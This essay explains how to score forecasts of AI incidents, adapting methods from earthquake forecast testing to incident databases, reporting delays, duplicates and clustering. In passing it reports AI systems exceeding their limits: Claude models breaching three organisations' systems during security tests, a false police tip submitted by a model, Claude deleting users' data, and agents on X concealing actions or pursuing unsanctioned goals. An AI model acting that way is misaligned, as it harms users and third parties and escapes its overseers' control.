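In *Towards improving the spatial testability of aftershock forecast models*, Khawaja, Maleki Asayesh and colleagues (2023) used simulated aftershocks to test two measures of yes/no accuracy. They found that at least 5% or 8% of cells, depending on the measure, had to contain an earthquake before a near-perfect forecast could be distinguished from an uninformative one. If that carried over to AI incidents, five incidents could support at most 60 to 100 cells, fewer than the 144 needed to cover twelve months, three categories and four levels of severity.

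A direct comparison between two forecasts is less sensitive to the number of categories. If both forecasters divide misuse into the same subcategories in the same proportions, the ratio of their rates is unchanged and so is the information gain. Subcategories add evidence only where the forecasters disagree about them. But the comparison still needs enough incidents. If the forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% is true, it takes about 15 incidents to reach an average likelihood ratio of 20 over a forecast of equal shares, and about 560 to reach the same ratio over a forecast of 55%, 33% and 12%.

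Testing more categories also raises the chance of a lucky result. A grader who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, one per category, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With bets, the grader can average the ten ratios, since an average of valid bets is itself a valid bet, as Henzi and Ziegel point out. A ratio of 20 in one category and 1 in each of the other nine averages to 2.9.

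Graders of AI incidents should therefore start with a few broad categories and split one only when it has enough past incidents, as Quadtree does with map tiles. They have to settle the categories before the forecast period. They can also calculate in advance whether the expected number of events could distinguish the forecasts, as Serafini and colleagues recommend. An expected count of five usually couldn't distinguish two forecasters who differ by less than a factor of two.

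## Turning AI incidents into a countable record

The calculations so far assume that there were five incidents in the invented year, but in practice somebody has to decide how many there were. Each extra incident triples the likelihood ratio in forecaster A's favour. A count of five favours A by 4.45 to 1, but if two of those incidents were doubtful and left out, the remaining three would favour B by 2 to 1.

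### What an earthquake catalogue provides

Seismologists rarely have this problem. Recordings from several seismometers can establish where and when an earthquake began and how large it was. Two agencies may publish magnitudes that differ by a tenth or two, but both are measuring a physical quantity, and the designers of a test can specify in advance which agency's figure to use.

Catalogues miss some small earthquakes, but seismologists can estimate the magnitude below which this happens. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. If a catalogue follows this pattern down to magnitude 3 but lists fewer earthquakes than expected below that, it is probably missing some. Seismologists call this threshold the magnitude of completeness, and they normally score forecasts only on earthquakes above it.

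No instruments detect AI incidents, and there is no agreed scale of severity. Nobody knows how severe an incident must be before it is almost certain to be recorded. Counting only the most notorious incidents would probably make the record more complete but leave even fewer events to score.

Self-driving cars offer the closest thing to a test of how complete an incident database is. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly from news articles, for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between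 the monthly counts was only 0.12, and it rose to at most 0.20 when one series was shifted by up to six months.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the state counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Small numbers also weaken the correlation. If collisions followed a Poisson distribution and a database recorded a random tenth of them, the correlation would still be only about 0.3. But more than half the months had no incident in the database, although the state recorded at least one collision every month, so a month without incidents in the database is poor evidence that few collisions happened.

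### How three databases count

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. Its director, McGregor (2026), put the total at 6,173 reports by May 2026 in the slides *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Several reports can describe one incident, so there are far fewer incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 in the spring in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and incident numbers have since reached 1783, according to the database's *Chatbot developers* page. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues also found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by the spring, so the record depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

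*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Under its rules, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They add a later article or lawsuit about the same event to the existing incident as another report. If the evidence for AI involvement is discredited, they may remove the incident.

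These rules change. The second version of the guide is dated 1 October 2026, so anyone who had forecast the database's 2026 count faced revised rules with three months left in the year. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set" and contrasts them with the clear definitions used in aviation.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that leaves most of these decisions to AI models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes clusters of news articles from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day. A small model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor lists the event under the most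 common label. To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model checks whether any match.

This produces much larger numbers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the spring, and by mid-September the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined. The hazards listed that week included a UN official's call for regulation and a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, so forecasting the combined total partly means forecasting how often people make such statements.

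The two databases also differ in what they include. The monitor has a page, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), on a July outage of Anthropic's Claude models, although service returned within an hour. Atherton and McGregor exclude outages, however many users complain, unless the outage causes serious consequences, such as an interruption of emergency care.

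The third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to label incidents in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk, rather than collecting its own. A forecaster would need these labels to set severity thresholds and categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of the labelling. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents and settled their differences, then MIT compared eight models' labels with the agreed ones.

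The reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act was 0.56, and four of the eight models did worse than chance on those levels. After MIT revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human agreement on every scale, but MIT had used the same ten incidents to make the revisions. Earthquake modellers would call that a retrospective test. MIT plans to hold back a separate set of incidents for future checks.

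Matching two people who often disagree is weak evidence that a model labels incidents correctly. Consistency is probably more useful to a grader. When MIT repeated the task, Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. A grader could choose one model and one set of instructions before the forecast period and use them throughout. But MIT intends to relabel the whole database with a newer model, which may move some past incidents across a severity threshold even though nothing about those incidents has changed.

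### Incidents that never reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record of it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If each filter let through 90% of the incidents that reached it, only 53% would reach the database.

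Suppose A's forecast of six incidents a year is exactly right, but the database records only half of them. The expected count is three a year, which favours B. B's lead grows by an average of 1.02 bits with each year of data, so B would be about 20-to-1 ahead after a little over four years. A can expect to beat B only if the database records at least 61% of incidents.

One remedy is to ask both forecasters to predict how many incidents the database will contain. If both expect it to record half of the incidents, A forecasts three and B forecasts one, and a count of three favours A by 3.7 to 1. With complete recording, six incidents would have favoured A by 13 to 1. Missing half the incidents therefore halves the evidence in bits, even when everyone knows what share is recorded. Usually nobody knows the share, so the score partly measures how well forecasters predict the behaviour of journalists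 and editors.

An editor's choice of what to search for can change the incident count. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, says that reports of manipulated election media led him to search older local coverage there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search would still have improved the score of a forecaster who had expected many political deepfakes.

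Searching social media can find incidents that news-based databases mostly miss. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, looking for systems that pursued goals their users hadn't set or concealed what they were doing. They found 698 such incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents of all kinds from November to January, according to the February edition of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The monthly number of incidents found on X rose 4.9-fold during the study, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold, so growing attention probably explains only part of the increase.

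Reporting laws could eventually provide a better record. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no one is required to combine or publish these reports.

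California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require only a handful of leading developers to report incidents. The reports cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither law requires individual reports to be made public. From 2027, California's emergency services office must give the legislature anonymised, aggregated information every year. If that includes a count, graders could use it, because scoring a rate forecast requires only the number of incidents in each cell. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI.

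For now, collisions in California are probably the best place to try the method. The state's criteria are standardised, companies face penalties for not reporting, and there are enough collisions to score forecasts against. Most of these collisions are much less serious than the incidents people worry about.

### Late reports

In July 2026, during Anthropic's testing or internal use, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic reported this and other unintended actions on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). A grader who relied on Anthropic's report would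 have missed the incident if they closed the third-quarter record on 30 September, or put it in the wrong quarter if they sorted incidents by publication date.

Delays are often longer. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, although a few very late reports probably raise that figure. If six incidents a year occurred at even intervals and each took 170 days to appear, a grader who closed the record on 31 December would find about three. The rest would appear the following year, too late to prevent a verdict for B.

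Delay also distorts the mix of categories. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, so a count with an early closing date will include most deepfakes but miss many self-driving incidents. This gives a forecaster who expects mostly deepfakes an advantage that disappears as the remaining reports arrive.

The dates in a database need checking too. Of the first 122 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, only 41 have an incident date in those three months, and 47 are from before 2026, including one from 2020. Forecasting how many incidents the database will add in a quarter is therefore very different from forecasting how many will happen. Some dates are also wrong. The list dates the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey to 3 February 2023, three days before the earthquake.

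### One incident or several

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. These duplicates can inflate counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm by a US user, or failed to discourage it. The monitor's matches rose almost tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

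A single entry can also cover a very large number of events. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them in two entries. The total for that year therefore depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts entries, deaths or conversations.

Anthropic's disclosures raise the same difficulty. Between April and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) counts these breaches as one event. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page lists incident 1627, which seems to concern only one of the three organisations. The OECD's monitor also has a mid-September entry about AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaping their controls,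 which may include the same breaches. Counting three incidents instead of one multiplies A's likelihood ratio over B by nine.

Anthropic's October report covers actions on several websites, including some run by US government agencies. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create one incident for a whole episode and another for any part of it with its own date, victim or consequences. The police tip might well qualify for its own entry. A separate entry would help people searching the database, but a grader who counted entries would count the tip twice, once as part of the episode and once on its own. Counting each website separately avoids this double entry but produces several incidents with one cause, while the Poisson distribution assumes that incidents are independent.

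### Whether AI was responsible

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool (Futurism, November 2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026).

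Segal's view doesn't settle whether the theft was an AI incident. Under the AI Incident Database's test, an editor would have to judge whether the hackers could have stolen the money in much the same way without the tool. The OECD's definition includes harm that the use of an AI system indirectly leads to, so the theft would probably qualify under it. The decision is worth 1.58 bits to A or B, the same as for any other incident, despite the enormous loss.

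If the theft counts, a grader still has to choose a category. The hackers used an AI system to do harm, which suggests misuse, but the tool also failed to block them, which could make the theft a malfunction. In the category example, the forecaster gave misuse twice the share it gave malfunction, so the grader's choice changes the total score by one bit.

Other disputes affect the gain more. In the same example, the forecaster gained 0.13 bits per event over equal shares. If it turns out that a person had secretly instructed the AI system behind the one unsanctioned action, that incident becomes misuse, and the gain rises to 0.65 bits per event. This is five times as large, although the forecast and the number of incidents are the same.

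### Rules to settle before the forecast period

A grader can't remove these uncertainties, but can fix the rules beforehand, as CSEP does, so that nobody can resolve them in favour of a particular forecaster. A test of AI incident forecasts needs at least six such rules.

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without an AI system |
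| Severity threshold | At least one death, or a direct loss of $1 million or more |
| Source | The AI Incident Database, using a copy saved on the closing date |
| Closing date | 30 June of the following year, for incidents that occurred by 31 December |
| Duplicates | One incident for each organisation or group harmed, however many reports describe it |
| Who decides | Two reviewers who have not seen the forecasts, with a third to settle disagreements |

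The threshold in the table uses deaths and money because reviewers often disagree about severity. They can dispute amounts too, but less easily than whether harm was "serious". The threshold would exclude the police tip and probably the outage, and would include the Binance theft if it meets the definition.

Waiting six months to close the record catches more late reports but delays the result, and the AI systems involved may be obsolete by then. Graders could publish a score at the end of the year if they label it as provisional and leave the final date unchanged. Without the saved copy of the database, nobody could reproduce the score later, because editors keep merging entries, revising dates and withdrawing incidents.

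Neither the forecasters nor the companies whose systems are involved should decide disputed cases. Hiding the forecasts from the reviewers is an easy precaution. If the reviewers disagree, the grader should publish the score under each reading as well as the final score. If two of the five incidents in the invented year are in doubt, the grader should report that the record doesn't favour either forecaster.

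## Clusters, shared causes and a changing rate

Five incidents may provide less evidence than five independent incidents would, even when nobody disputes the count. If a single software flaw caused three of them, a forecaster who failed to anticipate the flaw made only one mistake. Most of the standard errors and likelihood ratios calculated so far assume that incidents are independent.

They need this assumption because the variance of a total equals the sum of the variances of its parts only if the parts are independent. When incidents tend to occur together, each pair also adds a covariance. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Clusters push the variance above the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. If the clusters themselves are independent and S is the number of incidents in a cluster, then

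$$\frac{\text{variance of the count}}{\text{mean of the count}}=\frac{E[S^2]}{E[S]}$$

The ratio is 3 if incidents always come in threes. It is also 3 if there is one cluster of six for every nine incidents that occur alone, so occasional large clusters can raise the ratio as much as constant small ones.

### Aftershocks

In the standard model of aftershocks, ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), every earthquake raises the rate of further earthquakes for a time. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, write the rate at time t as

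$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_j<t}k(m_j)\,g(t-t_j)$$

Here μ is a constant background rate, k(m_j) grows with the magnitude of earthquake j, and g shrinks as time passes. Aftershocks can set off their own aftershocks. Statisticians call this kind of model a Hawkes process. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) explains that events in a Hawkes process cluster more often than Poisson events do.

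Suppose each event directly sets off b others on average. A share b of all events are then aftershocks, and over long periods the variance of the count is 1/(1 − b)² times its mean. Kagan put the share of dependent earthquakes at about 0.2 above his threshold of magnitude 5.8, and expected them to have little influence on his results. If b is 0.2, the variance is 1.56 times the mean, which raises a standard error by a quarter. His standard error of 0.21 bits for the northwest Pacific would become at most about 0.27, which is still small compared with a gain of 2.4 bits. The true standard error is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation treats all earthquakes as equally productive, and large ones set off far more aftershocks than small ones.

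### A wider distribution for Italy

Italian earthquake counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. In *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, Maximilian Werner and his co-authors counted earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in 20 five-year periods from 1907 to 2006. The mean was 8.55 and the variance 23.73, a variance-to-mean ratio of 2.8. Over ten-year periods the ratio was 3.8. Four of the 20 five-year counts fell outside the Poisson distribution's 95% range, compared with about one expected.

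They therefore tried the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for the extra variation:

$$P(n)=\frac{\Gamma(\tau+n)}{\Gamma(\tau)\,n!}\,\nu^{\tau}(1-\nu)^{n}$$

Γ extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The negative binomial has mean τ(1 − ν)/ν, and its variance is the mean divided by ν, so when ν is one third the variance is three times the mean. Over the twenty periods, the fitted negative binomial scored 7.8 bits better than the fitted Poisson distribution, more than enough to justify the extra parameter.

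The results of several tests depended on the choice of distribution. The RI forecast predicted far fewer earthquakes than the others. With Poisson limits, the N-test rejected it in four of five ten-year periods, but with negative binomial limits it passed all five. Five other forecasts each failed one period under the Poisson distribution and none under the wider negative binomial. Werner and colleagues warn that these passes were to be expected, since they had estimated the extra variance from the same earthquakes.

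The wider limits also make bad forecasts harder to reject. RI predicted too few earthquakes, but the negative binomial test rejected it only when the researchers extended the record to 57 years and 83 earthquakes.

Extra variance in a count can have more than one cause, and the cause can't be identified from the count alone. Werner and colleagues point out that a negative binomial distribution can arise from events that trigger other events, or from independent events whose underlying rate varies. In both cases the rate changes over time. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) concludes that accepting the negative binomial's better fit means abandoning time-independent forecasting.

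Forecasts can still be ranked when events cluster. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues scored forecasts for Italy on earthquakes that happened after the forecasts were made. No model adequately described how the earthquakes clustered in space, but they found that the models' ranking was stable over time. They suggest that ten years of Italian data can separate the better forecasts from the worse ones.

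### How clustered are AI incidents?

AI incidents can share a cause in ways that earthquakes can't. A new model reaches millions of users on the same day with the same faults, and criminals copy attacks that worked. Between late December 2025 and early March 2026, six X users separately reported that Claude had deleted their data, including a mobile app's directory, a set of user accounts and a Downloads folder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted these as six incidents, which is reasonable for a database, but a single tendency in Claude may have caused all six.

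An AI incident can also make others less likely, because a company can suspend the system involved, which nobody can do with an earthquake fault. Uber suspended testing within nine days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. When the self-driving company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none, according to Abraham and colleagues. If companies always responded like this, incident counts could vary less than the Poisson distribution predicts.

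A few studies have measured the variance of AI incident counts.

| Data | Counted by | Variance relative to a Poisson count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving incidents, AI Incident Database | Month of the incident | 1.2 |
| Self-driving incidents, AI Incident Database | Month of the report | 12 to 14 |
| Deepfake incidents, AI Incident Database | Month, allowing for a changing rate | 1.85 |
| AI agents acting against users' wishes, posts on X | Day, allowing for steady growth | 1.80 |

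The first three figures are from Abraham and colleagues and the last is from Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Press attention probably explains most of the difference between the first two rows, since the database's 75 self-driving incidents had 565 reports. Counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure how news spreads. On X, for example, one case of an AI agent deleting someone's emails drew 112 posts.

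The ratio of 1.2 could understate the true clustering, as could Abraham and colleagues' finding that a negative binomial model fitted those counts hardly better than a Poisson one, because incomplete recording lowers the ratio. If a database records a random share p of incidents and the true ratio is D, the recorded counts have a ratio of only 1 + p(D − 1). Recording one incident in ten would turn a true ratio of 3 into 1.2. Short counting periods also make clustering harder to detect because they split long clusters, so monthly or daily ratios may understate the variation from year to year.

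Nobody seems to have measured how often one AI incident sets off another. Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes processes, but their data were too sparse to estimate one reliably. Better data could consist of counts in fixed intervals instead of exact times, since *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) adapts the model to such counts for use in incident monitoring.

### What clustering costs

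Forecasters A and B expect six and two incidents a year. If the true mean is five, a variance-to-mean ratio of 3 would raise the variance of the count from 5 to 15. Each incident adds 1.58 bits to A's gain over B, so the standard error of the total gain would rise from 3.5 bits to 6.1, compared with a gain of 2.15 bits. The five incidents would be as informative as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent incidents.

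The likelihood ratios shrink as well. Suppose both forecasters keep their means but use negative binomial distributions with a variance three times the mean.

| Incidents in the year | Likelihood ratio, Poisson | Likelihood ratio, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 to 1 for B | 9 to 1 for B |
| 2 | 6.1 to 1 for B | 1.5 to 1 for B |
| 3 | 2.0 to 1 for B | 1.1 to 1 for A |
| 5 | 4.45 to 1 for A | 2.3 to 1 for A |
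| 7 | 40 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for A |
| 18 | 7 million to 1 for A | 21 to 1 for A |

A year now needs 18 incidents, instead of seven, to favor A over B by 20 to 1. If A is right, fewer than one year in fifty has that many. No single year can favor B by 20 to 1, because even a year without incidents favors it by only 9 to 1.

A grader who ignores the clusters and keeps using the Poisson ratio will make more mistakes. Suppose B's mean of two is right but the variance is six. Then 5.9% of years have seven or more incidents, and each of those years yields a false 20-to-1 verdict for A. If the counts were Poisson, only 0.5% of years would. The betting guarantee of at most 5% fails here because it requires B's whole distribution to be right, not just its mean.

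The same effect appears in a real result from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who tested whether incidents on X had increased by more than the growing number of posts about AI would explain. The Poisson model gave a p-value below one in a billion. When they allowed for overdispersion, the p-value rose to 0.006, which is still significant but much weaker evidence.

### A rate that keeps moving

Waiting for more incidents would provide more evidence, but the rate may change in the meantime. For the incidents on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimate growth of about 47% a month. They can't tell how much of it comes from changes in how AI systems behave, from more people using AI agents, or from users paying more attention. If growth continued at that pace for a year, more than two-thirds of the year's incidents would fall in its last three months, so a forecast for the whole year would depend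 mainly on its assumption about how long the growth lasts.

Rates can also jump. The AI Incident Database recorded 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before March 2022, and an average of 6.5 a month from then until September 2025. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of better face-swapping tools. A forecaster using five years of earlier data would have expected about three incidents a year, but the average after the jump was 78 a year.

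Pooling several years can hide such a change. Suppose two incidents occur in the first year, four in the second and six in the third. B's forecast of two a year matches the first year exactly, and A's forecast of six matches the third. Over all three years, A leads by 1.7 bits, or about 3 to 1, which doesn't describe the first or third year well. Someone who had forecast two, four and six would be another 3.1 bits ahead of A.

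The log score can handle changing rates as long as forecasters may revise their forecasts before each period. But a long record can't establish how good a single fixed forecast is, or guarantee that a forecaster who did well on last year's systems will do well on next year's. Publishing the gain for each period alongside the total at least lets readers see whether a different forecaster has taken the lead.

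### Incidents per year or per mile

Some changes in the incident rate only reflect changes in how much a system is used. A forecaster can allow for these by predicting incidents per unit of use, such as per million miles driven. The grader multiplies the predicted rate by the miles actually driven to get the expected count, then scores the forecast in the usual way.

Suppose a forecaster expects 1.67 incidents per million miles and 6 million miles of driving in a year, which gives a forecast of about ten incidents. The cars actually drive 9 million miles and have 15 incidents. The forecast rate per mile was right, but the forecast of ten incidents scores 1.6 bits below a forecast of 15, entirely because the forecaster underestimated how far the cars would drive.

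The figure of 1.67 comes from Abraham and colleagues, who compared 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. Incidents per month were roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than by more danger. The evidence is thin because the decline has a p-value of 0.27 and the miles cover only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

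Most AI systems have no record of use comparable to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of stars that users had given eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with less weight on older stars. Between February and September 2025 there were 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the record. Relative to the stars, and after adjusting for media attention, the rate was close to its historical average. The researchers leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the measure of use had just grown faster than the incidents.

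Forecasts of incidents per year seem better for anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions, because the harm depends on the total number of incidents. Forecasts of incidents per unit of use are better for judging whether the systems are becoming safer. A grader can score both if reliable usage figures exist and everyone has agreed on their source in advance.

### Questions that share an answer

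The answers to yes/no questions can depend on each other even when incidents don't. Suppose A and B forecast whether at least one incident will occur by the end of March, June, September and December. If one occurs in February, all four questions resolve yes.

| Deadline | A's probability | B's probability | A's gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| June | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
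| September | 0.989 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| December | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The gains add up to 2.12 bits, or 4.4 to 1 in A's favour. The real evidence is 0.98 bits, or 2 to 1, because the first answer determined the other three. Asking about each quarter separately avoids this double counting.

Other questions overlap less completely. One new model might affect questions about fraud, cyberattacks and privacy breaches at once. If the score differences on m questions all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, they are worth

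$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, fifty questions are worth 8.5, and no number of further questions can bring the total to more than ten. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for part of this dependence, but only over many periods.

Forecasters share errors too. If they read the same news and talk to each other, a surprising incident will lower most of their scores at once. If ten forecasters' gains over last year's rate have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the same formula shows that their average is about as informative as the results of 1.2 independent forecasters. Shared errors largely cancel out when two forecasters are compared, so the comparison can show which is better even if it can't show whether either is good.

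### Remedies and their price

Seismologists have traditionally removed aftershocks from the catalogue and scored forecasts only on the main earthquakes. A grader of AI incident forecasts could likewise count each cluster once. Werner and colleagues object that the label "aftershock" depends on the model and can only be applied afterwards. Both objections also apply to labelling incidents as having a shared cause. Counting the six Claude deletions as one incident instead of six changes the Poisson likelihood ratio between A and B by a factor of 243, so the rule for counting clusters must be set before the forecast period. Counting each cluster once also ignores its size. A flaw that harms five hundred companies would count the same as a flaw that harms one, although people most want to be warned about the larger one.

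Alternatively, the grader can keep every incident in the score and use the clusters only for the standard error. To do this, the grader draws whole clusters at random from the record, with replacement, and recalculates the score, repeating the process many times. The number of clusters drawn should also vary, or the standard error will leave out much of the uncertainty. For a total gain, the grader can get nearly the same answer by adding up the gains within each cluster, squaring each sum, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the five incidents form one cluster of three and two single incidents, the standard error of A's gain over B is 1.58 × √(9 + 1 + 1), or 5.3 bits. But three clusters are a poor guide to other years, and resampling can never produce a cluster larger than the largest on record.

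The most thorough solution is to ask forecasters for a probability for every possible count, as Werner and colleagues suggest for earthquakes. Forecasters who expect clusters can then include that in their forecasts, and the log score shows whether they were right. For example, two forecasters might both expect five incidents, one with a Poisson distribution and the other with a negative binomial whose variance is 15. The second would score 0.8 bits worse than the first in a year with five incidents, but 5.5 bits better in a year with fifteen.

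This requires much more from forecasters than a single rate. If one cause can produce incidents in several categories, they must also describe how the counts vary together, not just give a separate distribution for each category. A few years of data can't show how wide the distributions should be. Even with twenty periods, Werner and colleagues' 95% interval for τ ran from −0.39 to 13.37, although τ can't be negative.

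A grader who has only rates can still report how the result depends on clustering, for example by giving the standard error for variances of one, two and three times the mean.

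## Scoring the AI incident forecasts that exist

Many people have published numerical forecasts of AI incidents, but a forecast can be scored only if it has a probability or rate, a closing date, and a definition of the incident that a stranger could apply. Most forecasts that meet these conditions have not reached their closing date, and those that have are mainly for yes/no questions about disasters that did not happen.

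### The forecasts on record

The most detailed forecast of incident counts won a 2025 hackathon run by Apart Research and BlueDot Impact, two AI safety organisations. The winning team fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database, letting the trend change in 2021 and giving recent years more weight. A second model divided each total among seven risk categories. The median forecasts are 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030. The 90% interval for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

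The team summarised this as a 6- to 11-fold rise within five years, starting from 215 incidents. It gives 215 both as the total for 2024 and as an adjusted figure for 2025. Starting from the median of 302, the rise would be 4- to 8-fold, so a grader should score the yearly counts and ignore the multiple.

*How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, covers only February to May 2026. Forecasters gave probabilities to five ranges for the number of healthcare incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor, a format that suits the log score well. The monitor had listed 59 for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the opening day, the crowd gave 72.5% to a count between 105 and 134, and 2% to 165 or more. If the count grew by the same proportion as it had from 2024 to 2025, it would reach about 180.

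Metaculus has mostly yes/no questions about AI disasters. Two of them closed at the end of 2024 and resolved no. The final community forecast was 0.5% for *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which required the disaster to be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, and 0.4% for Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). Others remain open, including one on whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, which the community put at 80%.

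Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a similar question with yearly deadlines, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. In July 2025, its traders gave a 15% chance of such an incident by the end of 2025, 34% by 2026, 55% by 2029 and 71% by 2030. If no such incident has happened before the year begins, those prices imply a 4% chance of one in 2029 and a 36% chance in 2030. Nobody is likely to believe the risk jumps that much in one year, so the difference probably reflects thin trading. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* covers the whole range of possible damage, but only three people had traded on it.

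Expert panels have forecast larger events. In May and June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions) gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a rough 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

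A panel run by MIT looks much more pessimistic. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to dangerous AI capabilities. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The last criterion may explain some of the gap between the panels, and forecasts that depend on it would be very hard to resolve.

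| Forecast | Format | Period | What counts | Resolved | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon projection | Yearly counts with intervals | 2025–2030 | Entries in the AI Incident Database | One year complete | Average error, interval coverage |
| Good Judgment Open | Five ranges | February–May 2026 | Healthcare entries in the OECD's monitor | Past its closing date | Brier score |
| Metaculus | Yes/no | To 2024, 2027 or 2031 | Cyberattacks and malfunctions above a size limit | Two, both no | Versions of the log score |
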